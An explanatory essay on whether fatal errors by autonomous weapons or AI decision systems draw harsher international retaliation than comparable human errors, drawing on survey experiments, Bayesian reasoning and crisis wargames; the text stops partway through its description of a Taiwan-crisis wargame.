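# Do deaths caused by machines escalate international disputes more than deaths caused by people?

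## What is being compared, and the terms needed to compare it

Scholars of international relations have long studied how one deadly incident can push two states toward a wider conflict. As armed forces hand more of the work of finding and striking targets to software, scholars have begun to ask whether a state whose people are killed by mistake retaliates harder if a machine made the mistake than if a person did. The answer matters to any navy or air force that operates close to a rival, because both machines and people make such mistakes.

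Suppose two states dispute a stretch of sea, and one night a patrol vessel fires on a foreign boat and kills six sailors. In one version, an officer on the vessel misreads a radar track, takes the boat for an attacker and fires. In the other, the vessel's software misreads the same track in the same way and fires without anyone's approval. Nothing else differs. If the sailors' government sends a protest note in the officer's case but shells a naval base in the software's case, the machine's role has made the dispute worse. The government could just as well respond more forcefully in the officer's case, or respond the same way in both.

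Only one known experiment has tested this comparison directly with human participants, so most of the evidence comes from related questions. It is a separate question whether AI systems choose more aggressive actions than people do when asked to advise or command in a crisis.

### The ladder of responses

Escalation means a rise in the intensity or geographical scope of a dispute. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, a dissertation on drones in crises, the political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2019) uses the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's hypothetical ladder of 44 rungs. The lowest rung is an "ostensible crisis", followed by political, economic and diplomatic gestures, then solemn and formal declarations. War between states is much higher. A state escalates vertically when it acts more intensely, for example by moving from sanctions to air strikes, and horizontally when it extends the dispute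 to a new area. Thomas Schelling, another strategist of the period, added the idea of thresholds, which separate a new kind of activity from more of the same.

Retaliating harder means choosing a higher rung on the escalation ladder. The sailors' government might recall its ambassador, seize a merchant ship, sink the patrol vessel or bomb its home port. These options have an order but no fixed distances between them, so an average shift of half a rung in a survey could mean that many people chose a slightly harsher response or that a few chose a much harsher one, such as bombing the port.

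Crisis stability is the degree to which states in a crisis are free of pressure to strike first or harder. If machine errors reliably draw harsher responses than human errors do, deploying error-prone machines near a rival reduces crisis stability. States can increase it with confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices, such as a hotline or a rule for encounters at sea, that lower the risk of one side misreading the other.

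### Who decides what

On a crewed ship or aircraft (some studies write "manned" or "inhabited"), the people who make the decisions are on board and share the danger. A remotely piloted drone has nobody on board, and a person steers it and fires from a distance. Lin-Greenberg's example is the American MQ-9 Reaper, whose operators may sit thousands of miles from the front. The operators are out of danger but still make the decisions, so if a Reaper crew bombs the wrong house, that is a human error, though headlines often attribute it to "a drone".

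An AI decision-support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, is software that analyses data or proposes targets but leaves the decision to people. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons. He described Maven to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* as a dashboard that gathers open and classified information for senior commanders and may give them increasingly specific recommendations. Horowitz worries more about such dashboards than about rogue drones because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

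An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's similar definition also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they need no further input to fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target and has little to do with how sophisticated the software is.

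| System | Who selects the target | Who fires | Whose error, in the patrol-vessel case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ship or aircraft | A person on board | A person on board | The officer's |
| Remotely piloted drone | A person at a distance | A person at a distance | The operator's |
| AI decision-support system | Software proposes, a person approves | A person | The software's, and that of the person who accepted its proposal |
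| Autonomous weapon | Software, within limits that people set | Software | The software's, though people chose to switch it on |

By Horowitz's count, about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. One such weapon is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can switch to automatic when too many missiles are coming in at once. American policy doesn't require a person to approve each shot. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025) complains that officials and commentators keep saying it does.

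Real systems can still be hard to categorize. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole attack without an operator, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. Some analysts concluded that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked autonomously in Libya's civil war, but the manufacturer disputes this. An injured state would face the same uncertainty. It would see the wreckage and the bodies, but it would largely depend on what the other side chose to tell it about the software.

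Diplomats have moved some way toward a common definition. After three years of work, a UN expert group agreed by consensus on a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, its chair told delegates at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's draft from the previous December, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), defined them as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in, even if a person had set the target's parameters beforehand. Diplomats are further from agreeing on legal rules. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts now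 have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument that may or may not be legally binding.

### Three situations that sound alike

People who argue about "drones and escalation" or "AI and escalation" are often talking about different events.

Sometimes the machine is destroyed rather than causing deaths. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia's response included air strikes on a Turkish supply convoy, sanctions and warships sent to the Mediterranean. Lin-Greenberg opens with this pair of cases, and the best-known drone studies have found similar restraint after the loss of a drone. But the state that showed restraint had lost equipment and no people. In the patrol-vessel story, the equivalent would be the sailors'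 government sinking an empty vessel and waiting to see what its owner did, so these findings are very limited evidence of how a government would respond to six deaths.

Sometimes a person controls the machine that kills, as in most drone strikes. The victims' government may well be furious, and may also think killing from a safe distance is cowardly or too easy for the attacker. These reactions concern remoteness, since a person still picked the target.

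Sometimes the machine kills through its own error. Only this situation tests the claim directly, and only when the death is compared with a matching one that a person caused by mistake. If an officer approves a wrong target that software proposed, the case falls between human control and machine error, and findings about it don't fully apply to either.

### Intent, recklessness, carelessness and accident

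A killing "by mistake" may be reckless, careless or a pure accident. A killing is intentional if someone meant to kill those people. It is reckless if someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, and careless if they didn't know of the risk but should have. It is a pure accident if everyone took reasonable care. Intent attribution is the judgement of whether a harmful act was meant, and by whom. Blame is the broader judgement that someone is at fault, whether through intent, recklessness or carelessness. A government can accept that nobody meant to kill its sailors and still blame the other side bitterly.

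Both judgements affect which rung a state chooses. Lin-Greenberg notes that a state may see an intentional act as a more serious affront than an accidental one and respond more forcefully, and that leaders can mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

When a person fires, the possible faults mostly occur around the moment of firing, such as failing to check the track again or to fire a warning shot. When software fires, there is no one to question about that moment, so investigators have to look back months or years, to the people who tested the system, set its limits and decided to switch it on in disputed water. A navy that knew its software confused fishing boats with attack craft at dusk and used it anyway would be reckless, while one that never ran the test would be careless. All four grades are therefore possible in both cases, but a study that calls one event "human error" and the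 other "AI error" leaves its readers to supply the grade, and they may supply different ones.

Some philosophers think that machines may create a responsibility gap, in which a machine does wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible. Horowitz holds that US law and policy require human accountability for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. This settles who must answer for the deaths under American rules, but not whom a grieving foreign public will blame.

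Algorithm aversion, another term from psychology, is the tendency to distrust or abandon an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it does at least as well as a person. It is only weak evidence that people would retaliate more harshly for deaths caused by machines, because declining to use a forecasting program again is quite different from wanting to attack a machine's owner.

### What a fair comparison requires

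To isolate the machine's effect, the two incidents must match in every other respect. They must involve the same number of deaths and the same two states, with the same history and military balance between them. The stakes must also match, because a killing during a blockade will draw a different response from one in a quiet year. So must the explanations given afterwards, which are easy to overlook. If one government admits within an hour that its officer blundered, and the other spends a week denying that its software was switched on, the second may face a harsher response because of the denial rather than the software.

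If one version of a scenario uses a crewed ship and the other an uncrewed one, the versions differ in the available excuse as well as in who or what caused the deaths. An officer who fires at a supposed attacker can claim to have feared for the crew, but the owner of an empty vessel cannot. It is better to keep people aboard in both versions and vary only whether a person or a machine misreads the radar.

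Researchers can't find such pairs in history, so they write them. In a vignette experiment, they randomly assign people to groups, which read versions of a story that differ in one detail and then answer the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers reflects the changed detail plus some random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

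Random assignment makes the readers alike. It can't make them imagine the same world, and this is the problem that Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out to formalise. Let Z be the version a reader gets (1 for software, 0 for the officer) and let B be everything that reader *i* believes about the background: how rich the state is, what sort of government it has, how hostile it was beforehand. Information equivalence is the requirement that

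B*ᵢ*(Z = 1) = B*ᵢ*(Z = 0) for every reader *i*.

Changing the one detail must not lead readers to infer other differences. If it does, the gap between the groups mixes the effect of the machine with the effects of whatever else readers inferred from the word "AI".

Dafoe and colleagues showed that calling a country a democracy also changes what people believe about its other features. They asked 3,080 Americans about attacking a country that was building nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. They then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier. In the barest version, the label shifted beliefs on all ten background questions, including the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. Asking respondents to treat the case as abstract did little to reduce this effect. Supplying extra facts reduced it mainly for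 beliefs about those facts and closely related ones. A story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy worked best. In that story, a gunman shoots a president, who either dies, opening the way to a military coup, or survives, and the country remains a democracy.

The patrol-vessel story has the same problem. A reader who learns that a state lets software fire its guns may conclude that the state is technologically advanced and so more dangerous, that it is reckless, or that it has fifty more vessels running the same faulty code. Any of these conclusions could raise the demand for retaliation, even if the machine's error didn't matter in itself. But it would be wrong to dismiss every study that leaves such inferences open, because in the democracy experiment the main result held under the stricter design and, if anything, grew slightly.

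There is also a case for leaving some of these inferences in. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the effect of a belief, with all else held constant, from the effect of a piece of information, which includes the inferences people draw from it. A real foreign minister would receive the information and draw those inferences. If news of an AI error makes ministers think the other side is reckless, and they hit back harder for that reason, the escalation is real, and a navy deciding whether to deploy the software would want to know about it. But the result would not show that people punish machine error as such.

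One of the designs that Dafoe and colleagues describe resembles the sea incident. Americans read about a tense dispute with China in the East China Sea. When the story varied whether China shot down a US military plane, the two groups of readers also differed in how much hostile intent they saw. That difference disappeared when a Chinese plane instead made several close passes and, on the third, either collided with the US plane or just missed it. The patrol-vessel story could use the same approach, with an officer and software running one ship on alternate watches and the foreign boat crossing its path on one watch or the other. Both groups would then picture a state that fields AI, and neither could infer from the AI alone that the state is richer or more reckless. The drawback is that readers who would punish the decision to field AI at all would do so in both versions, so the difference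 between the groups would not include that reaction.

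## Reasons a machine's error could bring more retaliation, or less

After the six deaths, the other side tells the sailors' government either that an officer misread the radar or that software did. There are several arguments for expecting a harsher response to the software's error, and several for expecting a milder one. Each depends on an assumption about what the injured side believes, and experimenters or historians could find evidence against each.

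### Arguments for a harsher response

People may expect machines not to make this kind of mistake. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a general expectation that computers will judge more accurately than soldiers, who sometimes mistake civilians for combatants. If the sailors' government shares that expectation, the failure will anger it more, and it may also doubt that there was a failure at all. But people also expect the opposite. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, written for the think tank CNAS, distinguishes two common intuitions about automation: that it is reliable and precise, as autopilots are, and that robots run amok. Scharre finds some basis for both, because an autonomous system may outperform people in normal conditions and then fail badly in conditions its programmers didn't foresee. Disappointed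 expectations would make retaliation more likely only if the first intuition dominates. If people who know that a system has a poor record react as harshly as people who thought it nearly perfect, disappointment doesn't explain their reaction.

Fielding a weapon without proper testing can look reckless in itself. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) warned that fear of falling behind could lead states to cut testing short, and suggested that similar pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. The US Secretary of War has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed", according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a campaign group's paper that argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. A foreign government whose citizens were killed by a machine's error could quote that phrase at the United Nations as evidence of recklessness.

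This argument assumes that the injured side blames the decision to deploy the machine. It might do so because the testing was poor, or because it objects to leaving lethal decisions to a machine at all. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* mentions research on national security experts in which the wish to punish that delegation may account for most of the retaliation. Publishing a good test record should soften the response if the grievance is poor testing, but should make little difference if it is delegation. Both explanations would be weakened if people blamed the decision to deploy the software no more than the decision to post the officer to the ship.

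A machine's error could bring more retaliation if the victims' government fears that it will happen again. A navy can quickly remove an officer who makes a mistake, but a software fault may be present in every vessel that runs the same code. Scharre worried that an autonomous weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that others of its type might fail at the same time. CNAS (2025) adds that groups of autonomous systems can have weaknesses that tests of a single system miss. The victims' government might therefore attack the remaining vessels to protect its other crews, even if it didn't want revenge, but only if it believed that those vessels shared the fault and were still running. Fear of a repeat would not explain a harsher response than an officer's error would have brought if the owner had switched off all the vessels and let outsiders confirm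 it.

Shared code also has an advantage, since one patch can correct every vessel faster than a navy can retrain all its officers. But a patch only helps if the code is faulty. As CNAS pointed out in its 2021 paper, an autonomous system can follow its programming exactly and still do something its commander would not have wanted a person to do in the same situation.

Other states may also suspect that a reported malfunction is a lie. A state that wanted to test a rival's resolve could fire on purpose and blame the software, and outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim. The national security site Lawfare argues more generally that lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of what its owner plans to do with it. *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis's 1968 article on how statesmen read one another, gives several reasons to expect suspicion. It proposes that decision-makers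 tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and their behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. When another state's action injures them, they tend to think the harm was intended. They also tend to forget that evidence for their own theory may fit a rival theory equally well, which matters here because a staged malfunction and a real one could leave the same wreckage.

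But these tendencies would also affect the officer's case, and a state can blame a panicked officer as easily as faulty software. The cover-story argument works only if people find a claim of software failure harder to believe than a claim of human error. A joint inquiry with access to the vessel's logs would help test this. If the inquiry confirms the malfunction and the injured side accepts the finding but still responds more harshly than in the officer's case, disbelief can't explain the difference.

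Punishing a culprit can partly take the place of punishing a state. The wish for retribution is very widespread: Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, cite research that found the principle of a life for a life in 57 of 60 tribes. An officer who causes deaths can stand trial. If software causes them and its owner has nobody to put on trial, the demand for punishment may fall on the state. What philosophers call the responsibility gap would then cause escalation. This argument fails if court-martialing the officer would do nothing to calm the public. It also assumes that the public sees no equivalent culprit behind the software, which is doubtful, because a government can dismiss the admiral who approved the system. If that dismissal would calm the public as well as a court martial would, the argument loses most of its force.

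### Arguments for a milder response

A machine's error could bring less retaliation because software can't hate anyone, and people punish accidents much less than deliberate harm. In *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants' average punishment score was about 55 for someone who hurt another person on purpose and about 21 for someone who did so by accident. Software also does little besides follow instructions, and *The psychology of volition* describes an economic game in which players did not punish someone they knew to be following printed instructions, even though that person cost them as much money as someone who acted intentionally.

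But both patrol-vessel incidents are accidents, so this leniency should apply to both. The machine's error should bring less retaliation only if people suspect the officer of some malice, such as contempt for the other nation or an eagerness to fire. If they rate the two incidents as equally unintended, the argument predicts no difference. The game is also an imperfect analogy, because its printed instructions presumably came from the researchers, whom the players had no reason to punish, while the vessel's instructions came from the rival state.

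A malfunction may make it easier for both governments to stand down. The owner can apologise without condemning one of its officers, and the injured government can tell its public that nobody meant to challenge their country. Dafoe and colleagues list incidents in which a difficult public apology reduced tension, including the 2001 collision between American and Chinese aircraft near Hainan Island, and note that an apology helps the injured side to save face. This works only if both governments want a way out and the injured public will let them take it. A government that blames a contractor's code may also concede less than one that admits its officer killed six people, so the injured side may value its apology less. If injured governments reject malfunction explanations at least as often as admissions of human error, then a malfunction does not make it easier to stand down.

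If software fires on a boat without a commander ordering that particular attack, the attack might look less serious than an ordered one, which looks like policy. But the other side may assume it was policy anyway. Jervis describes a case from the late 1880s, when Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Decision-makers tended to assume that their own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy, so they grew more suspicious of each other.

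A killing by software may even look more official than one by a lieutenant. A lieutenant can panic, misunderstand or disobey, but a suspicious minister may think that software only follows rules the rival state wrote in advance. The lack of an order to fire helps the machine's owner only if the injured side separates the firing from the earlier decision to deploy the machine. If researchers tell people that nobody gave an order and their answers don't change, the argument that the lack of an order reduces retaliation is weak.

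### A worked example

Some of these arguments turn on how far the killing changes the injured government's estimate of the other side's intent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what the change depends on. Let H mean that the other state had hostile intent and let E be the killing. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

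Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the incident the sailors' government put the chance of hostile intent at 0.2, and that it thinks a hostile state would fire on such a boat with a chance of 0.5. The chance that a state without hostile intent would fire depends on whether a person or a machine was reading the radar.

| Who or what fired, as the injured government sees it | Chance of the killing if the other state is innocent | Chance of hostile intent after the killing |
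|---|---|---|
| A human crew | 0.01 | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.008) ≈ 0.93 |
| A machine it thinks error-prone | 0.05 | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.71 |
| A machine it thinks near-perfect | 0.001 | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0008) ≈ 0.99 |

A killing by a machine can look less deliberate than one by an officer if the injured government thinks the machine errs more often than a crew would, and more deliberate if it thinks the machine errs less often. The government will judge by its own estimate of the error rate, which may be far from the owner's test results. A navy that boasts that its targeting software is flawless will find it harder to plead a malfunction later.

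The table assumes that a hostile state is equally likely to attack with a crew or with a machine. It might prefer the machine, because the state could then blame the attack on an error. But even if a hostile owner's chance of firing the error-prone machine rises from 0.5 to 1, with the table's other numbers unchanged, the estimate of hostile intent reaches only 0.83, still below the crew's 0.93.

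The government might treat the deployment of such a machine as a sign of aggression. If that raised its estimate before the killing from 0.2 to about 0.56, the error-prone machine and the crew would end up level at 0.93. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a similar effect in a formal model of cyberattacks, where a defender receives only an unreliable signal of who attacked. In that model, an attacker that becomes more aggressive also becomes more "suspect". The sailors' government differs from that defender because it knows who did the killing but is unsure whether anyone meant to.

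A second killing a week later would make the gap between the officer's case and the software's much wider. If human errors are independent of each other, the chance of another innocent error is again 0.01, and the estimate of hostile intent rises to 0.998. If the software has a standing fault, a repeat is quite likely even when the owner is innocent. If that chance is 0.5, the same as for a hostile state, the second killing is no evidence about intent and the estimate stays at 0.71, though the government has every reason to fear a third killing.

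### Retaliation when nobody meant it

Believing that a machine is error-prone helps to clear its owner of malice, but it also makes the owner look careless. In the example, an innocent state that relies on the error-prone machine is five times as likely to kill foreign sailors in such an encounter as one that relies on a human crew. A government that fully accepted that a malfunction caused the deaths could still want to punish the recklessness, or to sink the other vessels before they fired again. It might also hope that a reprisal would persuade other navies to keep similar machines in port.

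People punish harm that nobody intended, at least in the laboratory. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided $10 with another by choosing and rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any die could produce any of the three. The second player could respond to both the choice of die and the result by adding up to $9 to the first player's money or taking up to $9 away. A selfish result lowered the average response by $4.29 compared with a fair one, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47 compared with choosing the fair die. None of the 30 responders based their decisions on intention alone.

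In another version, the first player had to roll a die that gave all three splits equal chances, and so had no control over the result. A selfish result then lowered the response by $2.17, about half as much. The responders evidently punished people more for bad luck when those people had some control over the odds. A navy chooses its odds in much the same way when it switches on fallible software or puts a fallible officer on watch, and the experiment doesn't show which choice people would resent more. Punishment also cost these players nothing, whereas a government that shells a naval base could start a war.

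Governments may also retaliate because they worry about what others will think of them if they do nothing. Dafoe and colleagues call this the logic of reputation and honour. An injury normally leads the victim to expect more harm from fighting on, which should make it more willing to yield. But if the injury looks like a test of resolve, backing down also becomes more damaging, since other states may conclude that they can push the victim around. If this added damage sufficiently outweighs the added harm expected from fighting, the victim becomes more willing to fight. Schelling used this logic to explain why the United States kept troops in Berlin during the Cold War. The troops stood for the country's pride and reputation, and if an invader killed them, their government could hardly fail to respond. In 1910 the French general Foch was asked for the smallest British force that would be of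 practical help. He answered that one soldier would be enough, and that the French would make sure that soldier was killed.

Pressure to retaliate can build without proof that a killing was deliberate. The American public was outraged when the USS *Maine* sank in 1898, although nobody knew whether the cause was a Spanish attack or an accident. The United States declared war a few months later. Leaders can resist such pressure, as Kennedy did after Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot during the Cuban missile crisis. *Tying The Adversary's Hands* (2018), a dissertation on provocation and inadvertent war, uses Chinese sources to examine how provocation affected China's war with India in 1962 and its border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969.

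Dafoe and colleagues conclude from historical cases that incidents seem more provocative when they look aggressive, disrespectful, public and intentional, and when nobody apologises. A machine's error may look less intentional than an officer's shot but more disrespectful, because the sailors' families may feel it as an added insult that no person made the decision.

The best evidence that deaths can provoke people without changing their view of the other side's intent comes from the East China Sea experiment mentioned earlier, which the same team ran with 1,761 Americans in February 2016. The share willing to use force to assert American claims was 40% among people who read of no incident and 64% among those who read that China had shot down an American plane and killed the pilot, but the shootdown story also worsened readers' view of China's intentions.

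The story in which a Chinese plane either just misses an American one or collides with it avoids that problem. Of those who read about the near miss, 46% supported force, compared with 58% of those who read about the collision, which killed the American pilot. Support for bearing economic costs was also higher after the collision, at 66% compared with 58%, but tolerance for military deaths and for the risk of war increased too little to distinguish from chance. Those who read about the collision also said that "punishing China" and honouring the dead pilot mattered more to their answers than those who read about the near miss did.

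Another group read that an American pilot had died on a routine patrol when the plane crashed in a storm. That death had no detectable effect on support for force, so a death in the disputed area was not enough to raise support unless it happened in a confrontation with the rival.

None of these stories involved an autonomous machine, and in both versions of the close encounter readers could blame a Chinese pilot for flying recklessly. The results still suggest how people might react to the patrol vessel. If the public in the sailors' country sees a software malfunction as a misfortune that could have struck anyone at sea, like the storm, it may accept an apology and compensation. If it sees an armed machine that a rival chose to send into disputed water, the malfunction is much more like the collision, and proof that nobody meant to fire may not be enough to prevent a reprisal.

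## The direct test: experts judge a rival's deadly accident with and without AI

One published experiment tested a case similar to the sailors'. In *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked US national security experts about an accident in which a rival's weapon kills American troops. The experts thought the accident more deserving of retaliation when it involved an AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg concluded that such experts forgive an AI system's error less readily than a similar error by a person.

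The comparison resembles the patrol-vessel story in the ways that matter most. In both versions, people die in an accident, and the experts are from the injured country.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size or margin of error. It also omits the number of experts, how the researchers recruited them, the wording of the scenario and the answer scale. The result could therefore reflect a slight hardening of views among many experts or a large one among a few. A navy deciding whether to send such weapons near a rival would worry much more about the large one.

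The term "AI-enabled" is also somewhat unclear. The comparison is with an accident involving *only* human operators, so people may have been involved in the AI version too. The experts may have been judging an error by the machine alone, or one that also involved an officer who approved its target. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg write of "errant AI systems", which suggests the machine alone, but "AI-enabled" could describe either case.

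Other research has separated these arrangements. Christopher Whyte, a security scholar at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, according to the school. The simulations compared no AI, AI as a decision aid, and AI with the authority to decide. Whyte was studying people who use AI in a crisis, and no known study has applied the same three-way comparison to a rival's deadly accident.

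### Does one distrust of AI explain both experiments?

In the paper's other experiment, the AI was on the experts' own side, and they were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. By contrast, AI made them more punitive in the experiment on the rival's accident.

Distrust of AI, the natural explanation for both results, can mean several things, and they don't all predict the same pair of results.

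| What an expert might believe | When AI analyses the expert's own intelligence | When a rival's AI kills American troops |
|---|---|---|
| AI often errs | Less willing to act | Less suspicion of a deliberate attack, but more blame for using the weapon |
| AI hardly ever errs | At least as willing to act | More suspicion of a deliberate attack |
| People should make decisions about killing, however well machines perform | Less willing to act | More anger at the rival for delegating the decision |

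The experts could have judged the rival more harshly because they believed AI rarely makes mistakes, but then they would have had little reason to hesitate over intelligence that AI had analysed.

A belief that AI often errs easily explains the hesitation. It explains the harsher judgement only if blame for fielding an unreliable weapon outweighs the benefit of the doubt about intent. That benefit was large in the earlier worked example, so an expert who reasoned this way would have to resent the rival's recklessness quite strongly to favour more retaliation.

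The objection to delegation is a good candidate explanation, both because it fits the two results without any such balancing and because of the research on security experts that Just Security mentions, but the pattern of results can't confirm it.

An expert might also trust a weapon's software but distrust an AI intelligence report, because recognising a ship on radar is a narrower task than working out what a foreign government is planning. Even an official who doesn't doubt the report's accuracy may be unwilling to start a war based on it. They can ask a human analyst how sure they are, which sources they relied on and what would change their mind, but an AI system can't answer such questions in the same way.

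In a real crisis, both effects could occur at once. Suppose the sailors' government uses AI to reconstruct the accident, and the reconstruction attributes the deaths to the patrol vessel's software. The government may be angrier because software killed its people, but less willing to act because the evidence came from AI. Experiments that test the two reactions separately can't show which would prevail.

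### What the experts may have inferred

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that experts are less forgiving of AI, which describes the experts' answers well. It is less certain as an explanation of those answers, because the experts may have inferred more from the phrase "AI-enabled weapon" than who or what made the mistake.

The experts may have inferred that the rival was reckless to deploy the weapon. Researchers could test how much this inference mattered by adding a version in which the rival had tested the weapon for years and found it less error-prone than its own crews.

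The experts may instead have pictured a more capable rival. A technologically advanced enemy is more threatening, which is a reason to respond firmly, but also more dangerous to provoke. It is harder to see why an enemy's sophistication would make retaliation more *deserved*. Capability therefore seems a weaker explanation than recklessness for the answers to this question, though it could matter a great deal when officials choose what to do.

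It is harder to rule out that the experts suspected hidden intent. If the scenario called the deaths an accident, as the abstract does, it left less room for suspicion, but experts who have spent careers studying rivals may doubt an announced malfunction. *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, the Cato Institute's summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg on these experiments, presents the results as evidence that AI can change how decision-makers perceive rivals. That claim is broader than the claim that people forgive machines less. If an expert thinks worse of a rival for using AI, the weapon's error might matter mainly because it draws attention to the rival's decision to use it.

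A follow-up could measure such inferences directly by asking respondents, after they read about the accident, how careful, capable and hostile they think the rival is. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment on public attitudes to "killer robots", examined three concerns that the follow-up could also ask about: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that it is unclear who is responsible when they go wrong, and that automated killing is undignified. Any of these could lead respondents to judge that retaliation is deserved.

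These doubts are about the cause of the effect, which could appear in a real crisis whichever inference produced it.

### From deserved retaliation to ordered retaliation

Someone can make the moral judgement that an act deserves retaliation without being willing to order it, since retaliation may lead to dead soldiers and a wider war. An official could believe that the country that owns the patrol vessel deserves to lose a naval base and still recommend a protest note because that country has more ships.

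In the East China Sea experiment described earlier, a fatal collision clearly raised Americans' support for force but had little detectable effect on their tolerance for military deaths or the risk of war. Similarly, the difference AI makes to what people think a rival deserves after an accident might shrink once they have to consider those deaths and that risk.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's intelligence experiment measured whether experts would take military action, which is closer to a decision. The two results therefore don't show that AI's calming and provoking effects roughly cancel out.

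In another study, Whyte put emergency management and national security professionals through simulated attacks. They were more hesitant, and doubted their own abilities more, when the threat was entirely AI-driven than when it came from human hackers, the VCU Wilder School reports. This doesn't contradict the harsher judgement of a rival's AI, because these were attacks and not accidents, and a person can be angrier about an event and also less sure how to respond to it. If officials react to a deadly AI accident in both ways, they may retaliate later than their anger would suggest, or not at all.

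Hesitation doesn't always calm a dispute, however. Officials who feel they don't understand the issue well enough may delay a decision until the facts are clearer, but they may also leave it to whoever seems most confident.

### Other people, other countries and an apology

National security experts are a sensible group to ask because some advise governments and others carry out government decisions. But unlike most citizens, they know that crews misread radar and that weapons fail in testing, and they may have firm views about military AI. The public might care less about whether an officer or a program made the error, or it might react more strongly to the idea of a killer robot.

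Recent research on the public has mostly addressed other questions. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much autonomy a system had. They measured support for using force, trust in the systems and how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. Respondents judged their own side's use of AI, so the results can't show how angry Americans would be if a rival's system killed Americans.

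There is even less evidence from other countries. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which reports a cross-national experiment, notes that earlier experiments on such weapons relied almost entirely on US respondents. Many of those experiments also used "terrorist" targets, which may have raised approval. Neither feature fits a dispute between two states, where the dead are soldiers or sailors serving a government.

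There is no strong reason to assume that Chinese, Indian or Iranian officials would answer as American ones did. A government that fields similar weapons might be lenient because it may need the same excuse one day, while one without them might see the accident as proof that a richer rival is willing to experiment on its people.

An apology could also change the result. The abstract mentions neither an apology nor compensation, and respondents who aren't told of any regret may assume the rival feels none. If an apology and a promise to switch off the software in every vessel removed the difference between the two cases, the harsher judgement would seem to reflect a demand for safety more than a refusal to forgive.

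Four years after publication, nobody is known to have repeated the accident experiment. Lin-Greenberg's September 2025 CV lists several working papers, but none is a follow-up on AI accidents. The central result therefore rests on one study of experts from one country, carried out before most people had used a chatbot.

### Wargames in which an AI weapon misfires

Researchers have since built crisis games around almost exactly this kind of accident. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on one played by 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds. The study was designed mainly to compare human players with language models, but the human games are informative on their own.

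The players formed 48 teams, each playing senior US officials who advise the president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group and fire light weapons at a helicopter, without hurting anyone. The group's commander asks to switch on an AI defence system that has never been used in a crisis. The system links the defences of all the ships and can fire by itself or wait for a person's approval. According to the briefing, full autonomy will make the ships 25–30% more effective in combat.

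Lamparth and colleagues varied what the teams learned about the system. Some teams read that it assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time, others 95–99%. Some had a crew with basic training on the system, and others had a well-trained crew. The teams then recommended rules for opening fire.

In the second half of the game, the president has switched the system on, regardless of the team's advice. After three days and hundreds of tense encounters, a destroyer linked to the system fires on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Chinese social media users celebrate the dead fishermen as heroes and call on their government to punish the United States. Some teams then learn that China is moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Others learn that China has condemned the attack but called for calm, and that its boats have withdrawn.

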